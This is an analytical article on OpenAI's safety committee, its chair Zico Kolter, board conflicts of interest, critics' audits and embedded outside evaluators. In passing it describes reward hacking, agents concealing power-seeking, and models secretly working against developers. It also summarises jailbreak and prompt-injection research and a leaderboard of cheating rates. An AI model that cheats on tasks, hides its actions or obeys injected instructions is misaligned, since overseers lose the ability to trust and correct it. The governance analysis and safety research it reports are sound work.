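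To deal with this, the agreements require directors who serve on both boards to take an annual course on their duties, taught by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Not For Private Gain also calls on OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. Having them would probably help more than a course, because if the nonprofit and the company disagreed about the committee's approval right, the nonprofit would need advice from someone who didn't work for the company. In October 2025, a company lawyer signed California's memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf.

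There is a reasonable argument for some overlap, because directors on both boards learn about the company's plans early and can vote on them, whereas Kolter and Christiano can only attend and listen. A committee of only outsiders might be more independent but less well informed. But one or two shared members would be enough to keep the committee informed, so the argument doesn't justify sharing nine directors out of 11.

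### Directors' outside business interests

In its September 2026 audit, Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Only one of them, D'Angelo, is on the committee.

| Director | Business tie | On the committee? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences | No |
| Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models | No |
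| D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer | Yes |
| Ogunlesi | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres | No |
| Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer | No |
| Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer | No |

Being a customer is the least worrying of these ties. A bank that uses OpenAI's models might want the next one sooner, but it has good reason to want a model that doesn't leak its data or attack its network. It can usually buy from a competitor if OpenAI is late.

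Investments are more serious because their value can depend directly on OpenAI's spending. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical audit from autumn 2026, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the restructuring agreements. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras. OpenAI was also in talks to buy power from Helion, in which Altman's stake was worth about $1.7 billion. In total, Altman held more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that did business with OpenAI.

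These holdings led the House Oversight Committee to open an investigation and ten state attorneys general to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public. Russell, in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*, reported that EyesOnOpenAI had asked California's attorney general to look into the Cerebras contract. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation had complained of "a bazillion conflicts of interest" when the restructuring closed (KPBS, 2025).

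The *OpenAI Report Card* calls the transactions "a pattern of self-dealing". A stake and a contract don't prove self-dealing, because a director can disclose an interest and stay out of the decision. OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict of interest policy, so it is hard to check whether its directors did so.

D'Angelo's stake in Cerebras, a chip supplier, matters most for the committee because he would vote on any long halt to training or releases, and such a halt could reduce OpenAI's demand for computing. A short delay to one model would hardly affect a chip supplier, and the committee doesn't buy chips.

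OpenAI has described every director except Altman as independent. Under the agreements, a majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides whether an outside interest disqualifies someone. Not For Private Gain accepted that the company complies if only employees count as insiders, but still rated it "potentially noncompliant" because most directors have business reasons to care how OpenAI performs.

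If all six directors with ties are excluded, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman remain from the company's nine, and two of those three are on the committee. The committee is freer of business ties than the board that appoints it, though Kolter has outside interests that the audit did not count.

### Paul Christiano joins

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's comparisons or ratings of a model's answers to train it to produce the kind they prefer. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests, and then joined the US government to work on testing frontier models.

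He still has a government job, as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in that role he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This is sensible, since otherwise he could be testing competitors' models for the government while helping to oversee OpenAI. But it also rules out a large part of the work he had been doing there, which was evaluating frontier models. The recusal does not restrict his work for the committee.

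Like Kolter, Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described him as joining both boards, but the nonprofit's announcement is the better source here.

Christiano, a new director, wrote in his personal statement that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI "to an acceptable level". He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but stressed that these were subjective beliefs with no precise model behind them.

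He argued that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without people. Each improvement would then produce better automated researchers, which could lead to superintelligent systems within months. He also argued that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thought recent incidents had shown that this danger was more than theoretical.

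Someone who believes this has a strong reason to vote for a delay when the evidence of safety is thin. Christiano's arrival also reduces the committee's dependence on Kolter, who had been its only AI researcher. If OpenAI's staff present a technical argument for releasing a model, two members can now challenge it, and they can challenge each other.

Christiano's appointment came while OpenAI faced heavy criticism over the Hugging Face incident. The timing does look convenient, and the *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses the appointment as looking like "a PR move". But Christiano said on his first day that the company was not on track, and if OpenAI had only wanted good publicity, it could have found a respected expert who was less likely to say that. He fits the OpenAI Foundation's description of the people it wanted, who were to be "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

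Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members took these risks. He had only just joined, so this is weak evidence about how they behave when a release is at stake. He also said that his joining was not an endorsement and asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is hard to apply to the committee while its proceedings are confidential.

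### Does he satisfy paragraph 14?

Christiano probably meets the requirement in paragraph 14 of California's memorandum, which gave OpenAI a year to have a second nonprofit director who doesn't sit on the company's board. There is some doubt because the paragraph refers to a "current" nonprofit director. If that means someone who was already a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum in October 2025, Christiano doesn't qualify, and one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. If it means someone who is a director at the deadline, he qualifies.

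The second reading makes more sense. The clause is meant to provide another director who isn't also responsible for the company, and Christiano does that at least as well as a colleague who had spent years on its board. The difference in overlap is also tiny. If one of the ten directors in August had left the company's board, 80% would have served on both boards, compared with 82% now.

The critics do not seem to be arguing for the stricter reading. The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that the appointment met the requirement, "but just barely", and criticizes OpenAI for acting at the last minute. That is a little unfair, since the deadline was about seven weeks away. A fairer criticism is that OpenAI filled two other seats in July and put both new directors on both boards.

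The OpenAI Foundation said the appointment "builds on" the 2025 governance structure and commitments, but did not claim that it fulfilled this one. California's attorney general could in principle insist on the stricter reading, though he has given no public sign of doing so.

### Part-time members and no known staff

The committee's resources look weaker than its membership. Kolter runs a university department, D'Angelo runs a company and Christiano advises the government. They are supposed to oversee safety across one of the world's largest AI developers in the time these jobs leave them, and that developer supplies most of the evidence they see.

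Staff could read the test transcripts behind a summary, repeat a test that looked too easy, or check a month after a meeting whether management had done what it promised. The nonprofit's right to access the company's employees and models is of little use if nobody has time to exercise it.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. It had hired nobody full-time until March 2026, and its first recruits included OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the nonprofit's AI resilience grants, and Jacob Trefethen, who leads its life sciences grants.

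Taylor's testimony at the Musk trial in May adds to the impression that oversight is not a priority for the nonprofit. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he answered that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". He said the nonprofit was "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization".

In fairness to Taylor, he was asked about research, and the nonprofit was never meant to run a laboratory. Not For Private Gain concedes this too. But he chairs both boards, and he described the nonprofit without mentioning that one of its committees can stop the company's releases. The nonprofit's home page gives a similar impression, presenting the OpenAI Foundation's work mainly through three priority programmes, including life sciences and AI resilience.

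Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report of 1 December that the nonprofit had hired more staff during the year. No public announcement appears to connect any of them with the committee. The committee probably has few or no dedicated staff, because critics have been asking about this since November 2025 and OpenAI could have answered them in a sentence. But an organisation might not announce a junior analyst, so the committee could have help that outsiders don't know about.

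A lack of money can't be the reason. The tax filing described in the same report valued the nonprofit's assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Nearly all of that was shares or rights to shares, which would have to be sold before they could fund salaries, but the nonprofit also planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026. Ten analysts at a generous $1 million each would cost 1% of that $1 billion.

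The analysts should preferably work for the nonprofit. The agreements allow the company to lend staff to the committee, and they would know its systems well. But they would eventually return to the managers whose decisions they had been checking, which would discourage them from finding fault.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The pilot could give the committee a source of information besides management if the assessors' findings reach its members directly.

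### Two audits by critics

Two groups of critics have checked OpenAI's conduct against the agreements. Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology wrote the Not For Private Gain audit with Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail of Encode. They regard the restructuring as "a major loss for the public", but they want the agreements to work, and they credit OpenAI where they think it has complied.

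EyesOnOpenAI probably wrote the *OpenAI Report Card*, which cites a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its own. The coalition asked him that month to investigate the Cerebras contract. According to the Economic Security Project, EyesOnOpenAI has more than 60 member groups and wants an independent charity to control the nonprofit's assets. Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the nonprofit was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Unlike the first group, the Report Card says it was "never realistic" to expect this structure to put the mission ahead of profit.

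| Subject | Not For Private Gain | OpenAI Report Card |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the company | Compliant, since it still holds the Class N shares | Met the minimum, "but not the intent" |
| Second separate director | To be determined (published before Christiano's appointment) | Met, "but just barely" |
| Staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | Doubtful |
| Mission | Compliant, with no announced change since the restructuring | Critical, because OpenAI dropped the reference to safety |

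Their verdicts on the mission differ mainly because they use different starting dates. The Report Card objects to a change OpenAI made as part of the restructuring, while the other group graded only what happened afterwards.

The *OpenAI Report Card* and Not For Private Gain agree about staffing, but the *Report Card* relies on Not For Private Gain's earlier work, so these are not independent findings. The *Report Card* also overstates the obligation by saying that the nonprofit must properly staff the committee. The memorandum requires the company to support the nonprofit as a whole, which makes it harder to prove a breach over the committee in particular.

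Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments. It found the company compliant with five, partially compliant with one and potentially noncompliant with three, but found no definite breach. It could not yet reach a verdict on another three. It marked the remaining eight "presumed compliant", usually because nobody had reported a problem and the relevant documents were not public. Those eight include the committee's approval right, so it only assumes that the committee's main contractual power still exists.

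California's attorney general is entitled to see the approval contract, and the memorandum also lets him hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, his office has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The investigation might establish what the committee knew.

OpenAI does not seem to have answered either audit point by point. When it announced Christiano's appointment, the OpenAI Foundation said the two attorneys general had "helped strengthen the governance framework". TechCrunch reported that month that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and that OpenAI did not respond when asked for his view of its approach to safety after them.

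Calvin's view is useful because he commented both before and after the committee's first year under the agreements. In November 2025 he was cautiously optimistic, partly on the condition that the committee could hire staff. He told O'Brien then that the commitments "could be a really big deal" if the directors took them seriously, but might turn out to be words on paper. In an audit ten months later, he and his co-authors called it encouraging that the committee had delayed releases, but warned that the nonprofit might not be exercising enough oversight and might lack the staff to do so. OpenAI had given no public sign of meeting his fairly modest condition that the committee be able to hire staff.

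### The first annual report

The natural deadline for OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, but the company does not appear to have published one by early December. OpenAI might argue that it could report on the full year only once it was over, so a few weeks' delay is not clearly a breach.

The report may contain little about the committee when it comes. As Ebrahim (2026) points out, the board of a public benefit corporation largely decides what to report. An account of grants for medical research and new products could satisfy the memorandum's wording while leaving out the oversight that the attorneys general negotiated over.

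Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to cover eight subjects, including how directors handle their divided duties and how the company told the committee about safety incidents. On resources, it asked for figures on the committee's funding, staff and access to OpenAI's technology, so that people could compare them from year to year.

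## What can a university professor add to a company's safety oversight?

The committee's five members will have to judge the evidence themselves, whatever staff OpenAI eventually gives them. A professor can do that without depending on OpenAI for a living, and one from the right field can tell when a technical argument is weak. Kolter's research prepares him well for some of the committee's questions and hardly at all for others. It doesn't help him discover what management leaves out. The outside researchers whom OpenAI agreed to let into the company in November 2026 may be better at that.

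### What academic independence can mean

People who call a professor independent may mean that he earns his living elsewhere, that he has technical knowledge the company didn't give him, or that he has a scholarly reputation to protect. Any one of these can be true without the others, and each affects a committee's decisions differently.

A professor risks less by voting against a company's management because he earns his living elsewhere. Kolter runs a department at Carnegie Mellon, so neither Altman nor the rest of the board can end his career. An OpenAI employee in his seat would risk a salary, and probably valuable shares, by opposing a launch that management wanted. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman don't work for OpenAI either, but a professor also has tenure, which makes it hard for a university to dismiss him over an unpopular decision. Tenure doesn't stop AI companies from cutting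 off his research money or consulting income if they provide it.

Technical knowledge helps a director question staff when they present their case for a release. A director who knows only what management has taught her can ask whether the staff are confident, but this won't help much because they will say yes. A specialist can ask why they tested the model against last year's attacks, or what happened in the runs they left out of the summary. A good question can delay an approval, but not if the relevant evidence never reaches the committee or the summary is so short that it leaves out the flaw. Specialists also tend to look hardest at the risks they know best, and colleagues who rely on them may overlook the others too.

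A professor's reputation depends on other researchers. If a model that Kolter had approved did serious damage, people in his field would want to know why the evidence had satisfied him, so he might demand better evidence beforehand. This incentive is weak while the committee keeps its proceedings confidential, because his peers can't see how he voted. They would see a disaster, but a reckless approval usually doesn't cause one, because the risks are unlikely. Reputation can also discourage scrutiny. Someone who has vouched for a safety process in court, as Kolter did in May 2026, has a reason not to discover that it was failing.

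Of these, his knowledge is the easiest for outsiders to check, because he has published it.

### What Kolter's research prepares him to judge

In July 2023 Kolter and five colleagues, led by his doctoral student Andy Zou, published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and until then people had mostly got round the refusals by hand, with clever wording. The team automated this by having a computer search for strings of text, often gibberish, that made a model more likely to comply when added to a request. The researchers ran the search on open models whose inner workings they could inspect, then tried the same strings on commercial chatbots. At best the strings worked on 87% of the test requests to GPT-3.5 and 47% of those to GPT-4, but on only 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. The team warned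 the companies before publishing. Blocking the published strings was easy, but a new search could produce more, so a developer couldn't show that a chatbot was safe by showing that it resisted every known attack.

Kolter also co-authored *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a public contest to make AI agents break their own rules. Contestants often did this by hiding instructions in material the agent would read during a task. They made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. But nearly all the agents exhibited most of the forbidden behaviours within 100 tries. Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

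This work is directly relevant to decisions like the release of GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in OpenAI's tests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model may refuse some requests every time, and OpenAI had other filters behind the refusals. But a director who knew the contest results would ask how many tries the testers had and whether they could learn from their failures, while one without that background might be satisfied with a large improvement on the previous model.

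An older line of his research is also useful, because someone who has done it is unlikely to mistake a good test score for a proof that a model is robust. Carnegie Mellon University credits Kolter with the first methods for creating deep learning models with guaranteed robustness, which means a mathematical proof that no change to an input, within a stated limit, can change the model's answer. Researchers can prove this for small, well-defined changes, such as slightly altered pixels in a picture, but not for everything a person might type to a chatbot.

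Kolter is well placed to judge whether a red team was strong enough, or whether an agent can safely read text from strangers. He should also be good at spotting when a result for one model is weak evidence about its successor. Christiano can now share this work, though his research focused more on training models to have the right goals than on breaking their safeguards.

Mental health is much harder for either of them to assess, although Kolter counts it as part of the committee's job. A machine learning researcher can measure how often a chatbot encourages a delusion in a test conversation. Determining whether months of such conversations make vulnerable people worse off takes clinical knowledge and careful comparison with people who didn't use the chatbot. Nobody on the committee appears to have a clinical background. Desmond-Hellmann, who trained as a doctor, sits on the nonprofit's board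 but not on the committee.

Robustness research won't settle legal questions either, such as whether the committee's approval right extends to a military contract. Seligman's experience is more useful for those. Robustness research also might not have helped with the Hugging Face incident, where a warning stalled between two teams. A good hospital administrator might have asked about that sooner than a professor of machine learning.

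### Studies of professors on company boards

Economists have studied academic directors, meaning company directors whose main job is at a university, mostly to find out whether they benefit shareholders. Francis, Hasan and Wu (2015), in *Professors in the Boardroom and Their Impact on Corporate Governance*, found that companies with such directors performed better, made better acquisitions, produced more patents and made less use of accounting adjustments that can flatter profits. They reported in a 2014 working paper of the same title that academics served on the boards of around 40% of firms in the S&P 1,500, a broad index of American listed companies, between 1998 and 2011.

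Successful companies may find it easier to recruit professors, which could explain the link with performance. Professors without administrative positions also accounted for that link. If running a department counts as an administrative position, Kolter belongs to the group that showed no such link.

Why a company appoints a professor may matter more than the professor's title. White, Woidtke and colleagues (2014) found in *Appointments of academic directors* that companies seemed to choose academics in science, medicine and engineering for their expertise, and that investors reacted favourably. Companies seemed to choose university administrators for their contacts. When OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment in 2024, it clearly presented him as an expert.

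A Chinese rule called Regulation 11 created a rough experiment by leading academics to resign from boards for reasons that had little to do with their companies' performance. Over the next two years, companies that had an academic director before the rule did worse than companies that didn't.

Atinc (2013) and two co-authors found much less. They expected academics to make boards more vigilant and improve companies' accounting results, but found neither effect. Investors still valued companies with academics on their boards more highly. One possible explanation is that a professor makes a board look better without changing what it does, which is what critics of OpenAI's committee worry about.

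*Academic directors, female directors and corporate governance*, a doctoral thesis at Coventry University, found that academic directors had no effect on company performance unless they held a senior academic post. Share prices rose on average when academic directors resigned, the opposite of what one would expect if investors valued them. Kolter holds both a senior academic post and an administrative one, so this thesis and the study by Francis and colleagues may support opposite conclusions about him.

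There is some evidence that professors accept a financial cost to protect other people. In a study of Chinese companies, *Business Professors in the Boardroom* (2021) found that business professors protected small shareholders against managers and controlling owners, but that the companies invested less efficiently. Its explanation is that professors have high ethical standards and care about their reputations, but lack industry experience. Giving up some investment efficiency for more protection might be a good trade for a safety committee. *Impact of professor‐directors on Chinese firms' environmental performance* cites earlier work by Cho and colleagues in which companies with academic directors had better ratings for donations, employee benefits and diversity.

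These studies provide little evidence about whether a professor makes AI safer. Most of them measure profits, share prices, patents or accounting quality, and the committee's members may not consider shareholders' profits when they decide on safety. More patents could even be a bad sign if the company was inventing dangerous things faster. Researchers can compare accounting results across thousands of company-years, but the disasters OpenAI's committee exists to prevent are rare and perhaps unprecedented, so there is no similar record from which to estimate a professor's effect.

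Kolter's job also differs from that of an ordinary academic director because he doesn't vote on the company's board. He and four colleagues share a specific power to halt releases, which few if any of the directors in these studies would have had. The finding that companies appoint scientists for their expertise seems most likely to apply to him, because it depends least on how one measures success. Even so, nobody could predict from these studies how Kolter will vote on the committee.

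### Researchers inside OpenAI

A professor on the board can stop a release but sees the company only part of the time. Outside assessors can't stop a release but can spend more time examining the company. OpenAI had let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a nearly finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't examine by testing the model.

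On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published its principles for the evaluators' work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would get time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could request redactions. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

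Their assignments differ. Apollo Research planned to send six people for four months to investigate whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR, which had already investigated the Hugging Face incident, would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities there. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, would mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's part looked much like contract work, though he was glad OpenAI would have the help.

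The fourth organisation, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, published the clearest terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff would see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, models' unedited reasoning, and many transcripts. OpenAI pays for computing and equipment but does not pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

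Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The prototype behind most of the damage at Hugging Face was internal-only, so the public might learn nothing from Transluce about the next one like it. But Transluce will give the committee its complete findings, and can take complaints about access straight to the committee. This arrangement is the best public evidence so far that the committee is getting information that management hasn't written.

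Apollo's agreement puts different limits on publication. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something, which is a useful protection, though readers would then know only that some evidence was missing.

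Critics objected mostly to the assessors' limited access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

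The critics are right about the September promise, since Transluce itself writes that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". But the promise isn't the only standard for judging the programme. Mowshowitz was also right to welcome it for letting capable outsiders examine training, because a narrow assessment can be valuable if everyone knows its limits.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI no longer agreed on how narrow their assessment was. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted it as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterized the initial access OpenAI had intended to give and that discussions were continuing, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI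 Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

Chen stressed that the access was "initial", which suggests that OpenAI may widen it. For now, Apollo can't insist on wider access, because OpenAI controls it. If Apollo has the same right as Transluce to go to the committee, Kolter and his colleagues could have to settle the argument. Neither side appears to have said whether anyone has asked them to.

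### Three dismissed researchers

Assessors depend on employees who will talk to them, and OpenAI may have made that harder when it dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported that OpenAI had dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

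In a public letter on 8 October, the three denied mishandling information and said the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI might use the case to justify giving outside auditors less access. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it.

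OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. It insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company that trains valuable and possibly dangerous models needs to control its secrets, and somebody can break a reasonable rule while doing safety work. Wang's account also suggests that OpenAI may have dismissed people for different reasons. But OpenAI gave so little detail that a cautious employee can't easily work out what she may tell an assessor, so she would probably say less, even if all three dismissals were fair.

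The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Kolter's university job should help here, because he could ask to see the evidence without risking his career, while a manager who questioned the dismissals might worry about being fired next. The committee does not appear to have responded publicly, though it may have looked into the matter privately.

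### Auditors and Anthropic's trustees

OpenAI has also agreed to hire an outside auditor under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. OpenAI and five other companies are to appoint auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before it is settled what they should check. OpenAI says its embedded assessments are part of how it meets its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz found this plausible.

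An auditor hired by the company it audits has a conflict of interest, because it may lose the client if it writes a harsh report. Listed companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but securities law sets out much of what those auditors must do. The Accord is voluntary, and its auditors have no announced power to stop a release.

Anthropic set up a different arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Christiano was one of its first trustees. As the company described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors, eventually a majority. They have no direct power over a particular model, so trustees who thought a release was dangerous would have to persuade the directors or replace them. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

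| | Access | Power to stop a release | Freedom to publish | Who pays | Who can end the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolter, as committee chair | Company board papers and committee briefings | Yes, with a majority of the committee | Little, because proceedings are confidential | His university, for his main job | The nonprofit's board |
| Embedded assessors | Selected models, records and employees | No | Their own reports, subject to redactions | Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers its computing costs | OpenAI controls access to its premises and systems |
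| Auditors under the Accord | Not yet public | None announced | Not yet public | Presumably the company | Presumably the company |
| Anthropic's trustees, as of 2023 | Advance notice of some major company decisions | No, but they choose directors | Unclear | They have no financial stake in Anthropic | Trustees choose their successors |

Like Transluce, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Refusing payment removes one reason to please a developer but leaves another, because an assessor can't do the work without access.

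Kolter's position is the only one in the table with direct power to stop a release, but it is among the worst for telling the public what is wrong, which the assessors do much better. The two could therefore make up for each other's weaknesses, provided the committee reads the assessors' findings before it decides on a model. Transluce's six weeks should end in January 2027, and its full report will give the committee an early chance to do so.

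## What conflicts come with holding both posts?

The most direct conflict comes from Gray Swan AI, a company Kolter helped start and now advises. It tests models for OpenAI and OpenAI's competitors, so he may have to judge evidence it produced. His university post brings less direct conflicts over money, openness and time. Nothing public suggests that any of these conflicts has changed a committee decision.

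### Fees and shares

OpenAI paid its outside directors nothing in 2023 but paid most of them between $127,500 and $143,702 in 2024, according to the tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. Kolter, who joined in August 2024, received $53,494, a rate of about $134,000 a year.

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 attributes all of this pay to related organisations, OpenAI's for-profit companies, and none to the nonprofit. So the business whose releases Kolter's committee can stop was paying him. The conflict looks mild, because OpenAI reported that no listed person's pay depended on revenue or earnings, so delaying a profitable model would not reduce his pay. He would lose the fee if the board removed him, but someone with his skills could probably earn as much elsewhere.

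The nonprofit could end this mild conflict by paying its directors itself. It can easily afford to now, though the expense would have been significant in 2024, when the outside directors' fees came to almost $1 million and the nonprofit reported total assets of $14.7 million.

Shares would matter more, because a long delay could reduce their value. Kolter does not appear to have said publicly whether he owns any OpenAI shares. OpenAI reported that three people listed in its 2024 return took part in an equity pay scheme, but it did not name them. They were probably Brockman, Sutskever and the treasurer, Chris Clark, because they are the only people in the return's detailed pay schedule and all three had worked for OpenAI. The pay figures don't show whether Kolter has equity, because the previous year's return left equity out, as Fortune (2024) pointed out, and the 2024 return gives no value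 for it.

The nonprofit's tax return for 2025 should show Kolter's first full year of pay. If the company lists on the stock market, its prospectus might reveal less about him than about his colleagues, because a prospectus normally gives the pay and shareholdings of the company's own directors, and Kolter is only an observer on its board.

### Gray Swan

Kolter lists two other outside roles on his website, as a chief expert at Robert Bosch, part of the German engineering group, and as a co-founder and the chief technical advisor of Gray Swan. When OpenAI appointed him, it named both companies and a past job at the software company C3.ai.

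The Bosch role raises few concerns beyond the time it takes. Bosch makes car parts, tools and household appliances, and a delay to one of OpenAI's models should affect it no more than it would affect any other large manufacturer.

Gray Swan is much closer to the committee's work. The Bradford Era (2024) linked the company's founding team to the 2023 research on breaking chatbots' safeguards. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company helps OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind stress-test their models before release. Gray Swan runs a public platform where people compete for prize money by tricking models into breaking their rules. It also runs private versions for AI developers, in which vetted testers sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models that have no guardrails.

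Gray Swan sells private evaluations, so OpenAI is probably a paying customer, but neither company appears to have published the terms. It is also unclear how large a stake Kolter has in Gray Swan, or whether its results reach the committee.

Suppose Gray Swan attacks a new OpenAI model for two weeks and reports that the safeguards held, and OpenAI's staff include this in their case for release. If Kolter doubts the result, he is criticising a company he co-founded. If he asks for more testing, Gray Swan might get the contract. If he holds up too many launches, OpenAI's managers might hire another tester. These incentives conflict, so the tie could make him lenient, or it could just as easily make him ask for more red-teaming than a model needs.

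Gray Swan's work for OpenAI's competitors creates another problem. Kolter may learn through it about weaknesses in their unreleased models, while he learns about OpenAI's from the committee's briefings. All of these companies have to trust him to keep the information separate.

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan began publishing its own model rankings, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, which means cheating to earn a good score instead of completing the task as intended. Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's models took the first four places, and its GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%. Two of Anthropic's models tied at 4.1%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of scenarios.

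So a company whose co-founder sits on OpenAI's board ranked OpenAI first. That is a reason to check the result but not to dismiss it. Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, so competitors can check its tests for bias. Its rankings also don't favour OpenAI everywhere, since Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, which hides hostile instructions in material an agent will read. Because the margins of error are wide, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is much less certain than the gap between both companies and the bottom of the table.

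Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Faisal does not report whether the policy covers Kolter's seat on OpenAI's board. Faisal also calls the tests independent and identifies Kolter only as Gray Swan's co-founder, so readers would not learn that he chairs the committee overseeing the safety of the top-ranked model. Mentioning that role whenever he comments on the rankings would fix this.

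### Disclosure inside OpenAI

According to OpenAI's tax return, directors complete a disclosure form every year, and the audit committee oversees the conflict of interest policy. Kolter has presumably declared Gray Swan on his form. Outsiders can't read the forms or the policy, because OpenAI releases such documents only when the law requires it.

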